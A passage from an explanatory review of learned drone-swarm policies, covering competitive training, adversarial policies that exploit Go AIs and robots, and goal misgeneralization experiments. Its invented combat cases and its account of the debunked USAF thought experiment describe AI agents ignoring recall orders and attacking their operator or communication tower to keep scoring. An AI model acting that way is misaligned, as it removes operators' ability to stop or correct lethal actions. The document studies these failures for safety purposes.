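| Pool of past evaders | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The strongest evader usually beat pursuers trained against a scripted evader because a pursuer crashed or left the arena. This happened in 84 percent of episodes, while the evader stayed free for the full ten seconds in 12 percent. Unfamiliar manoeuvres thus made the pursuers fly badly as well as choose poor tactics.

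The pool produced much better pursuers, but the last column overstates their skill, because the strongest evader came from the same training and they had practised against its predecessors. The middle column is a fairer test because its evader came from a separate training run. The pursuers also learned to exploit the penalty that kept evaders in the middle of the arena, by pushing the evader to the edge of its zone and catching it as it avoided crossing.

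### Two drones trained by racing each other

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two policies in simulation by having them race each other, then flew them on real 32-gram quadrotors at the University of Pennsylvania with no further training. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. The reward included small penalties for crashes and rapid rotation but had no term for speed or overtaking.

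The usual method trains one drone alone and rewards progress at every step:

reward = previous distance to the next gate − current distance to the next gate

Rewarding a drone for progress toward the next gate works on an open track but penalizes detours. When the researchers placed obstacles that forced the drone to move away from a gate before reaching it, the policy trained on progress completed none of its 50 simulated runs on either of two tracks. Without obstacles, it had completed 50 and 49.

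Competition also produced tactics that nobody had programmed. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival into the gate's frame. After an opponent crashed, the policy flew its drone more cautiously, and average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres a second.

In the simulated comparison, neither the competitive policy nor the single-agent policy failed or collided. On real drones, the competitive policy failed and collided substantially less often than the single-agent one. Its average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres a second, compared with 0.76 for the single-agent policy. Both had trained with the same simulator and randomization and flew on the same hardware. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that an opponent that is also learning acts as a kind of domain randomization because it keeps creating new situations, but they did not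 test this explanation.

The competitive policy had its worst real-world results against a weak opponent. This opponent had trained with a mixture of progress and overtaking rewards, transferred poorly to real drones and consistently lost to the other policies. Its three races against the competitive policy were all draws, meaning that both drones crashed out. The competitive policy crashed twice while it had a clear lead, and once at the start, when both drones rushed into the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to the opponent's behaviour, which they say put their policy in situations outside its training.

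Three races per pair is a very small sample. The competitive policy had won 66 percent of 50 simulated races against the same opponent on the same track. If it won real races at the same rate, it would win none of three only about 4 percent of the time, so its performance probably fell. The size of the fall is unknown, because even a policy with a true win rate of 63 percent would have a 1 in 20 chance of winning none of three races.

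The drones flew in a hall 22 metres long and 5.5 metres wide, where 25 motion-capture cameras tracked their positions at least 100 times a second. The leading drone therefore had accurate information about its opponent's position when it crashed, but it had no experience of an opponent that flew like that. Part of the sim-to-real gap it faced came from the other drone, which flew differently on real hardware than in simulation. The same could happen within a swarm, because each drone is part of the others' surroundings. A teammate with a damaged rotor might disrupt undamaged neighbours.

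Other real races have shown similar weaknesses. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a crash in a multi-drone final in which no team had implemented true collision avoidance. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that an autonomous racer flew more consistent laps than a champion pilot but was much more vulnerable when the two shared a track.

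### Sandia's game of tag

*Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper by Llanes, Williams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a team of evaders trained to reach a goal guarded by an equal number of pursuers. The simulated pursuers could accelerate harder than the evaders, so a lone evader had little chance. The evaders learned to cross paths and swerve so that the pursuers collided with each other, clearing the way to the goal. All the evaders on a team ran the same network, which makes this a learned swarm policy.

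The pursuers followed one of two hand-written rules. In pure pursuit, a drone steers towards its target's current position and matches its velocity. In augmented proportional navigation, it responds to the rotation of the line between itself and the target, and also to the target's sideways acceleration. The researchers measured the share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation:

| Teams | Evaders' training | Pure pursuit | Proportional navigation |
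|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | As a team | 96.5% | 94% |
| 2 against 2 | One against one | 23% | 9.5% |
| 2 against 2 | Without pursuers | 14% | 11% |
| 4 against 4 | As a team | 86% | 54% |

A hand-written cooperative strategy from an earlier study succeeded in 79 percent of two-against-two contests with pursuers that used proportional navigation, and took about four times as long as the learned policy. Learned teamwork therefore gave a clear advantage against these pursuers.

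That advantage depends heavily on the pursuers' limitations. Each pursuer knew only its own state and that of its assigned target, so it could not avoid the other pursuers. The evaders observed every drone and knew which pursuer was chasing which evader. In the real flights, the evaders also seem to have exploited the way the guidance formula responds to sideways acceleration. Llanes and colleagues noticed that they moved up and down to draw the pursuers after them.

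A small change to the pursuers' rule, which the study did not test, could remove most of the evaders' advantage. If the pursuers broadcast their positions and stayed half a metre apart, they would rarely collide, and the evaders would need another way past faster opponents. As a rough indication of how difficult that is, policies trained without teamwork succeeded between 9.5 and 23 percent of the time with two drones a side. Results with four drones a side also suggest that the pursuers' rule matters, since switching it from pure pursuit to proportional navigation cut the evaders' success rate from 86 to 54 percent.

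The real test used four small quadrotors, two on each side, tracked by motion capture. Llanes and colleagues changed the drones' control limits to suit the hardware and retrained the policy. They also counted two pursuers as colliding when they came within 50 centimetres of each other, rather than 20, which made the evaders' main tactic easier to complete. The evaders flew past the pursuers, then turned and led them together before going to the goal. Llanes and colleagues describe performance as comparable to simulation but give no success rate.

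*Teaching drones to play tag*, a Sandia National Laboratories news release on the project, suggests that the work could help defend critical facilities against hostile drones. Opponents in that setting would choose their own rules and could change them after watching the defenders fly.

### New layouts, new teammates and lost drones

In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed the surroundings but kept the same opponent. Their system, OPEN, controls three pursuers that chase a faster evader among four or five cylindrical obstacles. To keep training hard but achievable, a program looks for layouts and starting positions in which the pursuers succeed between 50 and 90 percent of the time, then creates variations on them. A second network predicts where the evader will go next, which helps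 when an obstacle hides it.

Drones trained with OPEN caught the evader in all 300 simulated episodes in each of two layouts not used in training. Drones trained with a standard multi-agent method caught it 78.3 percent of the time in one layout and 61.7 percent in the other. This is strong evidence that varied training helps with new arrangements of familiar obstacles, but much weaker evidence about new opponents, because the evader always followed the same formula, which pushed it away from pursuers, obstacles and walls. In real flights, three physical drones chased a simulated evader five times in each layout and took about as long to catch it as in simulation.

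Drones that train together develop conventions, such as one always going left while the other goes right. These can fail with an unfamiliar teammate that has learned a different convention. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *HOLA-Drone* by training a single learner to cooperate with a varied pool of partners. Their program estimates how much each partner contributes to the teams it joins, and schedules more practice with the ones that contribute least.

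In simulation, a drone trained with HOLA-Drone joined two unfamiliar drones to catch two evaders that flew twice as fast. The teammates came from a pool of four, ranging from a simple greedy rule to an expert flocking rule. Over 150 runs per method, HOLA-Drone succeeded in 82 percent and the next best method in 72 percent. Its collision rate was still high at 13.67 percent, although the best rival's was 22.67 percent.

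When HOLA-Drone was paired with unfamiliar partners that were all copies of one learned policy, episodes lasted an average of 61 seconds, compared with 60 for a team that had trained together by self-play and 76 for the next best method for working with unfamiliar partners. Li and colleagues also flew HOLA-Drone's policy on real drones under motion capture, but only to show that it could run on them. They warn that some pursuers flew aggressively and dangerously to make a catch.

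Losing drones can create an unfamiliar team even if every survivor runs the original policy. If two of six searchers are shot down, the survivors have gaps in their observations and must also divide the area among four, which they never learned to do in training. One may have learned to leave the far side of a ridge to a neighbour that is no longer there.

Designers can largely solve the problem of gaps with a network that accepts any number of other drones, as HG-STR does. The racing policy of Geles and colleagues, which also works this way, trained with four drones but completed every real race alone and in groups of two and three. A version that received its opponents as a fixed, ordered list performed much worse when entries were missing or in a different order.

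Sharing work is harder than racing because a search team has to cover the area of a drone that drops out, whereas a racer can ignore a lost rival. In one of OPEN's unseen layouts, the three pursuers block three escape routes. If one pursuer is lost, the other two cannot block all three routes and need a different tactic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN's policy accepts different numbers of drones but needs retraining to perform well with a different number. Neither OPEN nor HOLA-Drone has been tested with drones lost mid-mission.

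### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

The opponents so far were trying to win a race or escape. An attacker can also train an opponent against one frozen policy to find its weaknesses, which game theorists measure as exploitability. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, and one trained against the runner won 86 percent. The trained blocker won without standing up, because its strange movements on the ground made the runner fall over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner nearly always won.

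Retraining the runner against this blocker taught it to cope, but a new blocker trained against the improved runner beat it in another way.

The same approach worked against far stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a Go program trained by playing against itself and stronger than any human player. Their attacking program won more than 97 percent of games, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then surrounded the group, and KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

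Later defences gave limited protection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Go programs that had trained on examples of the attack, trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, or used a different type of network. Some resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three kinds of program in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games, respectively.

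An enemy could not easily copy this method against a swarm. The attackers in these studies played a huge number of games against the exact program they wanted to beat. To do the same, an enemy would need a copy of the drones' neural network, perhaps from a captured aircraft, and an accurate enough simulator to attack it in. Real drones are also limited in which manoeuvres they can perform. But Pelrine's games show that once someone has found a weakness, a person may be able to exploit it without the network or a simulator.

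People can also find weaknesses by improvising. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how a team working for DARPA spent six days training a detection system on marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the system's robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The test shows how quickly people can find behaviour that designers left out of the training data. But it tested a single robot's perception and involved no coordination between drones, so it is weak evidence of how a swarm policy would behave.

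### How far opponent pools and adaptation help

Supporters of learned policies can argue that these failures come from narrow training. On this view, a policy trained against enough different opponents should be ready for most new ones, and the ability to adapt in flight should help it handle the rest. Recent experiments support the claim about varied training more than the claim about in-flight adaptation.

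Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, compared training against the latest opponent with training against a growing pool, in one-on-one pursuit. Their preferred method chooses opponent j from a pool of N with probability

p = 0.7/N + 0.3 · c²/C

Here c is the share of games the learner currently fails to win against that opponent, and C is the sum of c² over the whole pool. The learner trains more often against difficult opponents but still practises against easy ones. For example, if it wins 90 percent of games against nine opponents and 40 percent against a tenth, it meets the tenth in 31 percent of training episodes and each of the others in about 8 percent.

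The researchers tested each method's final policies against learned opponents from the other methods. They scored each pair of policies by the lower of its win rates as pursuer and evader. Training against the latest opponent scored 0.27, training against a pool of opponents chosen with equal probability scored 0.40, and weighting the pool towards difficult opponents scored 0.59. Even the best method therefore lost about two games in five in its weaker role. When the researchers varied the starting positions, the three scores fell to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44.

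Adding opponents to training can also create unexpected weaknesses. The weighted method was worse than the equal one at catching an evader that hovered. The sampling program had grouped hovering with circles and figures of eight under one difficulty score, so success against the moving evaders reduced practice against the hovering one. Because the researchers had tested hovering separately, they were able to find the problem and fix it by giving hovering its own entry.

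The team also flew 42 engagements with two real 40-gram drones. In 31 of these, the pursuer had trained with the weighted pool, and it caught its target 27 times. It caught all three human-steered evaders, and the learned evader escaped a human-steered pursuer all three times. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues treat these six flights as a qualitative check, because the person could only command velocities and could not match the learned policy's agility. The flights used motion capture and full batteries in a space without obstacles.

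The most favourable evidence comes from drone racing. Geles and colleagues trained their policy in a league of its own past versions and policies trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, it completed more of the race on average than policies from any of the other training methods, and its average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of drones trained alone. Many of the opponents came from the same kinds of training as the league's members, so they were not entirely unfamiliar.

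The races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, were a more independent test because the policy had never trained with a human. In five one-on-one races, the learned policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed an average of 53 percent of the distance. When three learned drones raced him together, they completed an average of 92 percent over four races. However, Schaepper was trying to win and had no reason to provoke a crash that would also end his own race. An enemy with cheap interceptors might willingly sacrifice one to destroy a drone. The policy also performed worse in crowded airspace, with average race completion falling to 56 percent when eight copies raced in simulation.

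These studies provide less evidence about adaptation in flight. The policies of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues have no memory, so they respond to an opponent's current position and speed but not to how it escaped five seconds ago. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest memory might help. Pasumarti and colleagues predict that more randomization in training and adaptation during flight could reduce crashes like those in their three draws, but leave this to future work.

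Of the methods discussed here, OPEN's prediction network comes closest to having a measured benefit. In the layout with three escape routes, adding it to standard training raised the capture rate from 61.7 to 88.6 percent. But the network learned from an evader that always followed the same formula. Its predictions could be wrong against an opponent that changes tactics, and an opponent that understood them could start in the expected direction and then turn. To prepare for this, training would have to include opponents that deliberately mislead the pursuers.

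Gavin and Bronz needed only hours to train both sides, so computing time is not the main obstacle to updating a pool. Before training, someone has to notice the enemy's new tactic, understand it and reproduce it in the simulator. Afterwards, someone has to check that the new policy still handles the old tactics. All of this has to happen before the enemy changes tactics again, which is hard in a war like the one in Ukraine, where countermeasures change quickly.

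## Goal misgeneralization in experiments and in possible combat cases

A drone policy can keep flying skilfully in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This is harder to detect than a crash, which is how many of Gavin and Bronz's pursuers failed when they met unfamiliar evaders, and it can do more damage. The main experiments on goal misgeneralization used single agents in simple computer games, not drones. An *agent* here is a policy together with the character it controls.

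### Separating the wrong goal from poor flying and from a bad reward

Suppose designers train the six searchers with a reward for finding the stranded vehicle, and every simulated vehicle stands on a road. In the field, the vehicle has rolled into a wood. The search could fail because the drones fly badly among trees, or because they learned to search roads. It could also fail if the designers had chosen a poor reward, such as one for covering ground instead of finding vehicles.

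| Failure | What the drones do | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Hit trees or circle aimlessly | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Search every road thoroughly and skip the wood | Low |
| Badly specified reward | Cover a lot of ground from too high up to see a vehicle | High |

Scoring a failed flight with the original training reward shows whether the reward was at fault. If the drones score highly while doing something nobody wanted, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this fault and goal misgeneralization can occur in the same system.

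A low score leaves the question of whether the drones were pursuing anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, answer it by comparing two explanations of the path an agent took. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal R. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without regard to any goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or rules under consideration:

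P_agent(path) = Σ P(path | R) · prior(R)

P_device(path) = Σ P(path | d) · prior(d)

The prior is the weight that each goal or rule has before anyone observes the path. By this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and P_agent is greater than P_device on average over its paths there. A flight that traces every road is quite probable for a drone whose goal is to visit roads and very improbable for a rule picked at random, but no goal explains an aimless path well.

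Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they generated with simple rules in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and about 7 percent for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so anyone testing a real swarm would have to compare its behaviour under different conditions instead.

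In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the policy be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new conditions, by which they mean that a little further training would make it do so. If the drones' cameras cannot pick out a vehicle under trees, skipping the wood is a capability failure, no matter how well they search the roads.

According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy can go wrong in this way only if its training is varied enough to produce general skills and includes a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. They expect policies to favour proxies that are simpler to learn or that give more frequent feedback. Roads could be such a proxy for a drone searching for vehicles, because it comes across a road every minute or so but finds a vehicle at most once per mission.

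### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still ran and jumped through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

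The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But going to the coin and going right produced the same behaviour in every training level, so training did not favour either one.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the agent was heading for it or simply moving right. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which suggests it had learned to move right. The critic had instead learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimates of future reward were highest there, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. Safety methods that rely on a critic, such as the one Zongo and colleagues used to choose false GPS positions, may target the wrong dangers if the critic has learned a proxy goal.

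In a further experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) made the agent pursue it much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins only by bumping into them. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

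A small amount of variation in the feature that mattered was therefore enough. Training on 100,000 levels with different enemies and obstacles had not helped, because that feature was the same in all of them. Similarly, designers of a drone simulator can randomize wind, weight and sensor noise extensively and still place every vehicle on a road.

It is hard to predict which proxy a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that agents in its mazes tended to favour shape over colour, although both teams used PPO and image-processing networks.

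### An agent that kept following its partner

One example from Shah and colleagues is closer to a swarm because it involves a second moving agent. The learning agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, in a simulated three-dimensional space 32 metres square with obstacles. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In some training episodes, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

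Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, steering well around the obstacles and repeatedly losing reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse. The agent observed its most recent reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following. Training had not taught it to use that information in this way, because the expert had always been right.

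For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure.

Most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from environments that researchers designed to produce it. This agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation, so it is somewhat better evidence that the problem can arise unplanned, although researchers still added the misleading partner deliberately as a test. One proposed remedy is to train the agent with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that it learns when to follow a partner.

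A policy can also learn a proxy goal that matches the intended goal only in short missions. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased them. Shields destroyed the monsters but earned no reward. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A swarm trained only on the opening minutes of a mission might likewise continue defensive manoeuvres long after the threat has gone.

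### When one training episode in 1,000 shows the difference

In CoinRun, making 2 percent of levels informative was enough to correct the agent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when informative episodes are much rarer.

Suppose every episode has a return between 0 and 1, and 999 training episodes out of 1,000 reward the proxy goal and the intended goal equally. In the remaining one, a policy that pursues the proxy gets 0 and a policy that pursues the intended goal gets 1. If both otherwise perform perfectly, their average returns are

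intended: 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 1 = 1

proxy: 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.999

The expected loss from having the wrong goal is 0.001. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best average, it may produce either policy. If both policies fail in 10 percent of ordinary episodes for unrelated reasons, telling their averages apart would take several hundred thousand test episodes for each.

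If every wartime episode separates the two goals, the proxy policy's return falls from 0.999 to 0. The first theorem in the 2025 study shows that if the share of training episodes that separate the goals is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

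*Regret* is the shortfall from the best return achievable in a particular episode:

regret = best possible return − return of this policy

The proxy policy has a regret of 0 in 999 of 1,000 episodes and a regret of 1 in the other. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that chooses training episodes to maximize the policy's expected regret while the policy learns to minimize it. Against the proxy policy, the adversary would always choose the episode where its regret is 1. This raises the expected regret from 0.001 to 1, so the wrong goal is no longer a negligible error in training.

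According to the second theorem, a policy within 0.001 of the smallest achievable worst-case regret loses at most 0.001 under any mixture of the episodes the adversary can choose. This assumes the policy observes everything relevant about its situation. The bound is weaker when some facts are hidden, as they would be for a drone that must choose a valley before it can find out which one is safe.

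Practical methods only approximate this adversary. One stores the episodes with the highest estimated regret and replays them often. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored episodes to create similar ones. Even an imperfect adversary can help a lot. If it raises the share of separating episodes from 0.1 to 10 percent, the average loss from pursuing the proxy rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

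Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with domain randomization in three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the policies on levels where the proxy usually led away from the intended goal.

| Intended goal and proxy | Share of separating levels that domain randomization needed | Regret-based methods |
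|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese; go to the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Reach the cheese; go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Open chests; collect keys | About 10% | Mixed: ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret |

One separating level in 1,000 was too few for domain randomization in all three worlds. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL pursued the intended goal in every world and at every share of separating levels tested, even 1 in 100,000. They could calculate these returns because the mazes were small enough to solve completely, but no such solution is available for a swarm flying against an enemy.

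Without exact values, the methods estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return ever achieved there. This failed in the world of keys and chests because a policy that keeps gathering keys rarely achieves a high return in a level with few chests. The estimate stayed too low, so the adversary was working with too small a figure for the policy's shortfall. Regret-based training therefore works best when designers can already calculate what good performance would be.

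The method also requires a simulator that can produce the separating episode and a reward that is correct when it does. In extra tests that started with no separating levels, ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization if its changes could create such levels. Otherwise, the adversary would have no separating levels to find, as when a drone simulator cannot represent a vehicle off the road.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

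A policy could instead detect that conditions have changed and hand control to someone who understands them. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They paired an ordinary agent that had learned to go right with an expert agent trained with coins in random places. Whenever the ordinary agent requested help, the expert chose the next action.

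Five versions of the method requested help when the agent's action probabilities suggested it was unsure. Two others used a separate program to detect unusual observations, either in the raw image or in the agent's internal summary of it. Across 1,000 test levels, every version collected more coins than the agent alone.

However, the five versions based on uncertainty mostly asked for the expert's help too late, at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. The agent's uncertainty stayed low until then because running to the right past a coin is the same action that had always worked. Asking at random moments worked better than all five and about as well as the two versions that looked for unusual observations, probably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

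To measure how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues then trained two help-seeking programs directly on the test levels, which could not be done in a real deployment. Both did far better than any other method. The program that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal summary asked less often when the coin was present (6.1 percent) than when it was absent (13.4 percent). It seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal summary did not represent the coin.

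A confidence threshold is therefore weak protection against a wrong goal in a swarm. When a drone flies towards the wrong target in clear air, its confidence may be as high as it was in training. The drone also needs a radio link to get help from its operator, and jamming could cut that link at the same moment as it changes the drone's situation.

### Three constructed combat illustrations

The following cases are invented. They apply the experimental findings to swarms and do not describe real weapons or incidents.

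In the first case, designers train a swarm to find air-defence vehicles, rewarding it for reaching a vehicle and confirming it by camera. Every simulated vehicle has its radar switched on. The drones can detect a radar from many kilometres away but recognize a vehicle only from a few hundred metres, so flying towards transmissions is the easier rule to learn. In the war, crews switch off their radars and put cheap transmitters in empty fields. The swarm divides itself efficiently among the decoys, without colliding, and flies past a vehicle that its cameras can see but whose radar is off. All the drones make this mistake because they run the same network.

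Testers could separate the two features by flying the swarm once against a silent vehicle and once against a transmitter with no vehicle. If the drones reach the lone transmitter as reliably as they reached vehicles in training but pass the silent vehicle by, that would point to goal misgeneralization. If they wander or collide in both trials, their capabilities have failed. The testers should also briefly train a copy of the policy with silent vehicles. If it quickly learns to approach them, the drones could already recognize a vehicle but had not learned to seek one.

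The second case resembles the experiment with the misleading partner. Followers earn reward for reaching an assigned area. In training, a leader with a better navigation system always flies there by a safe route, so followers can reliably earn the reward by staying close to it. An enemy later spoofs the leader's satellite signal and draws it towards a line of guns. The followers' own receivers still work and show that they are leaving the assigned area, but the followers stay in perfect formation with the leader.

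Removing the leader can show why followers stay with a misdirected one. If they reach the area by themselves, they can navigate, and they follow the misdirected leader because they learned the wrong goal. If they get lost, they depend on the leader because they never learned to navigate. The reward also needs checking. Liu and colleagues rewarded their simulated followers for staying close to the leader, so followers trained that way would be doing what they were rewarded for if they followed it into danger.

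The third case concerns recall orders. A team learns to reach a target and attack it, and in one training episode out of 1,000 the operator calls it back on the way. In that episode, the team earns full reward for obeying the order and nothing for ignoring it. As in the worked example, a team that always carries on loses only 0.001 of reward on average. In the war, operators recall a third of all missions because targets often turn out to be civilian or to have moved in among friendly troops. The team attacks as accurately as before, but it ignores the recall orders and completes attacks it should have abandoned.

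If drones fail to return after a recall order, investigators would have to confirm from the drones' logs that the order arrived before blaming the policy, since the drones would also fail to return if the message were jammed. They could then check whether the drones turn back for another reason, such as a low battery. Drones that return safely when the battery runs down but not when the operator recalls them have the skill to return. Designers can guard against a wrong goal without relying on training by having conventional software take control from the network whenever a recall order arrives, though this does not help if the order is lost.

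### The Air Force drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about a military drone turning against its own side is often told as an example of an AI with the wrong goal. It comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The Society's account of the talk, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023), describes a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator to approve each attack. In this account, the drone killed the operator for refusing approval. After being trained that this would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

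No such test took place. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that it had run any such simulation. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment originated. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI* (2023) explains that Hamilton wanted to persuade the audience that discussions of military AI have to include ethics.

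The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves. As a thought experiment, it illustrates a badly specified reward. To use invented numbers, suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points, a mission has ten sites, and the operator refuses three of them.

| Behaviour | Points under the first reward | After adding a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every refusal | 70 | 70 |
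| Kill the operator and destroy all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroy the tower and then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Both rewards give the highest score to behaviour that nobody wanted. The drone in the story pursues exactly what earns points, in the simulation where it trained, so it has not carried a proxy goal into new conditions. A better reward would deduct, say, 20 points for every site destroyed without approval, so that attacking all ten sites without any approvals would score −100.

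Goal misgeneralization could occur even if the reward were corrected. If operators approved almost every attack in training, the drone could learn to destroy every site it found, as in the recall-order case.

The story also doesn't explain how a drone would learn to attack its operator. A drone can learn this by trial and error only if the simulator lets it destroy the operator and ends the operator's refusals once the operator is dead. The War Zone asked why the designers would merely deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could make such attacks impossible.

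### Whether it has happened in combat, and whether a swarm can have a goal

There appears to be no documented combat case of goal misgeneralization, in a swarm or a single drone. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but starts tracking aid convoys. The scenario does not specify what the drone learned in training, so the drone might be bad at telling a convoy from a military column, which would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

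The lack of confirmed combat cases is only weak evidence that goal misgeneralization is rare. To confirm a case, investigators would need to know that a learned policy chose the drone's path, what reward it was trained on and what it observed during the flight. They would also have to repeat the situation with one feature changed. A wreck and a video taken from the ground provide none of this. The laboratory results do not show how often the problem occurs either, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples deliberately.

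A sceptic might object that current swarm policies are too narrow to be described as having goals. The network in *LEARN*, for example, only turned a short list of measurements into thrust levels, with no plan or representation of a mission. On this view, a swarm that flies to decoy transmitters has learned a misleading correlation, like an image classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow around them, and calling this a "goal" makes an ordinary error sound like a decision.

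The usual reply is that the definition requires only behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a policy when it performs some task well, and they say it need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. They even count the wolf classifier as an example. The test that Langosco and colleagues propose allows for the sceptic's alternative, because it compares how well a simple rule and a goal explain the path.

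Brown and Young provide some evidence that the goal description is useful even for very small agents. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects. The agents had never faced such a choice in training. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. On pairs not used to calculate the scores, the prediction was right 89.73 percent of the time. We would not expect a collection of unrelated reflexes to produce such consistent preferences.

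Langosco and colleagues admit that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework. Each drone may behave as if its goal were to stay near its neighbours, while the group behaves as if its goal were to reach a transmitter, and their definition of goal misgeneralization does not settle which description to use. The definition also applies only where the drones remain competent. Many of the failures in contests with unfamiliar opponents were crashes, which are failures of competence and should be addressed by improving how the drones fly.

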